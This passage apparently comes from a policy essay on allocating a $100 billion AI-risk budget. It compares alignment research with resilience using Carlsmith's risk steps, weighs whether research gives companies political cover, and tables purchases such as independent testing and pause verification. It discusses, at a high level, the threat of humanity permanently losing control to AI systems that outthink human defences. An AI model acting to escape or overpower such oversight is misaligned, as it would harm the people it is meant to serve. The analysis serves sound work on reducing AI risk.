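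Carlsmith's six steps help compare resilience with research. Alignment research mainly affects the third step, whether aligned systems are much harder to build. Resilience mainly affects the fifth, whether the harm grows until humanity permanently loses control. The table shows how much the overall risk falls if the probability of either step falls by one percentage point.

| Whose estimates | One point off step three | One point off step five |
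|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 0.13 points | 0.13 points |
| Lifland | 0.40 points | 0.38 points |

A point is worth almost the same in either place, and in all four cases far more than the 0.021 points that the strictest test requires of $100 billion. The better purchase is therefore whichever point costs less. Resilience has had less attention from people worried about AI, so its first points may well be cheap. This is a good argument for moving some of the $100 billion to resilience, but not all of it, because defences that people operate may fail against systems that can outthink them. Lifland's 80 percent for the fifth step suggests that he expected such defences to fail.

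Resilience is also too broad a category to budget for. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to narrow it down, using indicators of a country's vulnerability and its capacity to cope. A government could use these to find its worst weaknesses and estimate the cost of fixing them. Institutional reform is harder to buy. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while trials still take years. Faster trials would deliver the benefits of AI sooner, but they need changes in the law more than money.

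### Does research give companies cover?

A large public research programme could make it easier for companies to keep building dangerous systems. Executives could point to it as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem, and politicians who had just spent $100 billion might feel that they had done enough. Bostrom lists as one possible good effect of campaigning for a pause that governments may fund safety work as a more acceptable alternative, but someone who wants a pause could read this as a warning that the funding might take its place.

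A small effect of this kind would cancel the programme's benefit. In the worked example, a five-year delay is worth a 7.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, after subtracting the lives lost because of it. If the programme directly reduces risk by 0.039 points but makes such a delay half a point less likely, the two effects roughly cancel. If its research instead made the delay half a point more likely, say by showing that a popular method fails on stronger systems, the programme's value would roughly double.

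Companies might also respond to safer methods by taking more risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company would launch a system with a 20 percent risk of disaster but not one with a 35 percent risk. Research that lowers the risk from 35 to 20 percent would then cause a launch that would not otherwise have happened.

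That mechanism requires companies to be holding back, and there is little sign that they are. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given risk estimates of about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build. If companies will launch anyway, better safety methods reduce the danger. The political worry is more serious, but the government can address it. Before the money goes out, it can publish the test results that would lead it to block a launch, and it can fund testers who are independent of the companies. Without such a commitment, supporters of a halt have good reason to oppose the programme.

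### Spending that several views support

A government can start spending before it settles all these disputes, because some purchases look good to people who disagree about nearly everything else.

| Purchase | Why supporters of a delay or halt want it | Why supporters of speed want it | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | It shows when to stop | It shows when waiting is pointless | It can find present harms too |
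| Ways to check that data centres are idle or within agreed limits | No treaty can work without them | They allow a short pause instead of an open-ended ban | They give governments early warning |
| Defences against pandemics and computer attacks | They protect people during a long delay | They make a fast transition less dangerous | They pay off even if AI is never the cause |
| Alignment theory | It uses the time a delay buys | It allows an earlier launch | It may show that the problem is harder than people thought |

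Testing has the widest support. When Bostrom added safety tests to his model, they improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios he ran, lengthening the average wait in four and shortening it in the other four. The gains were small, at most 3.6 percent, partly because he assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests. They also depend on decision-makers acting on a bad result.

Ways to verify a pause are probably the most underrated thing to fund. Bostrom is wary of moratoriums, but he can imagine the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle. If better verification tools made the five-year delay one percentage point more likely, they would lower the risk by 0.075 percentage points after subtracting the lives lost because of the delay. On the strictest valuation, that is worth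 about $360 billion, and the tools would presumably cost a small fraction of that. The programme as first described funds alignment, tests and control. Ministers who put the risk at 35 percent should add verification, even if they hope never to call for a pause.

Work that makes today's chatbots more obedient has much narrower support. Companies will pay for it themselves, people who want to halt AI development think it speeds up the industry, and it adds little to a country's defences. If the budget can't cover everything, this work should be cut first.
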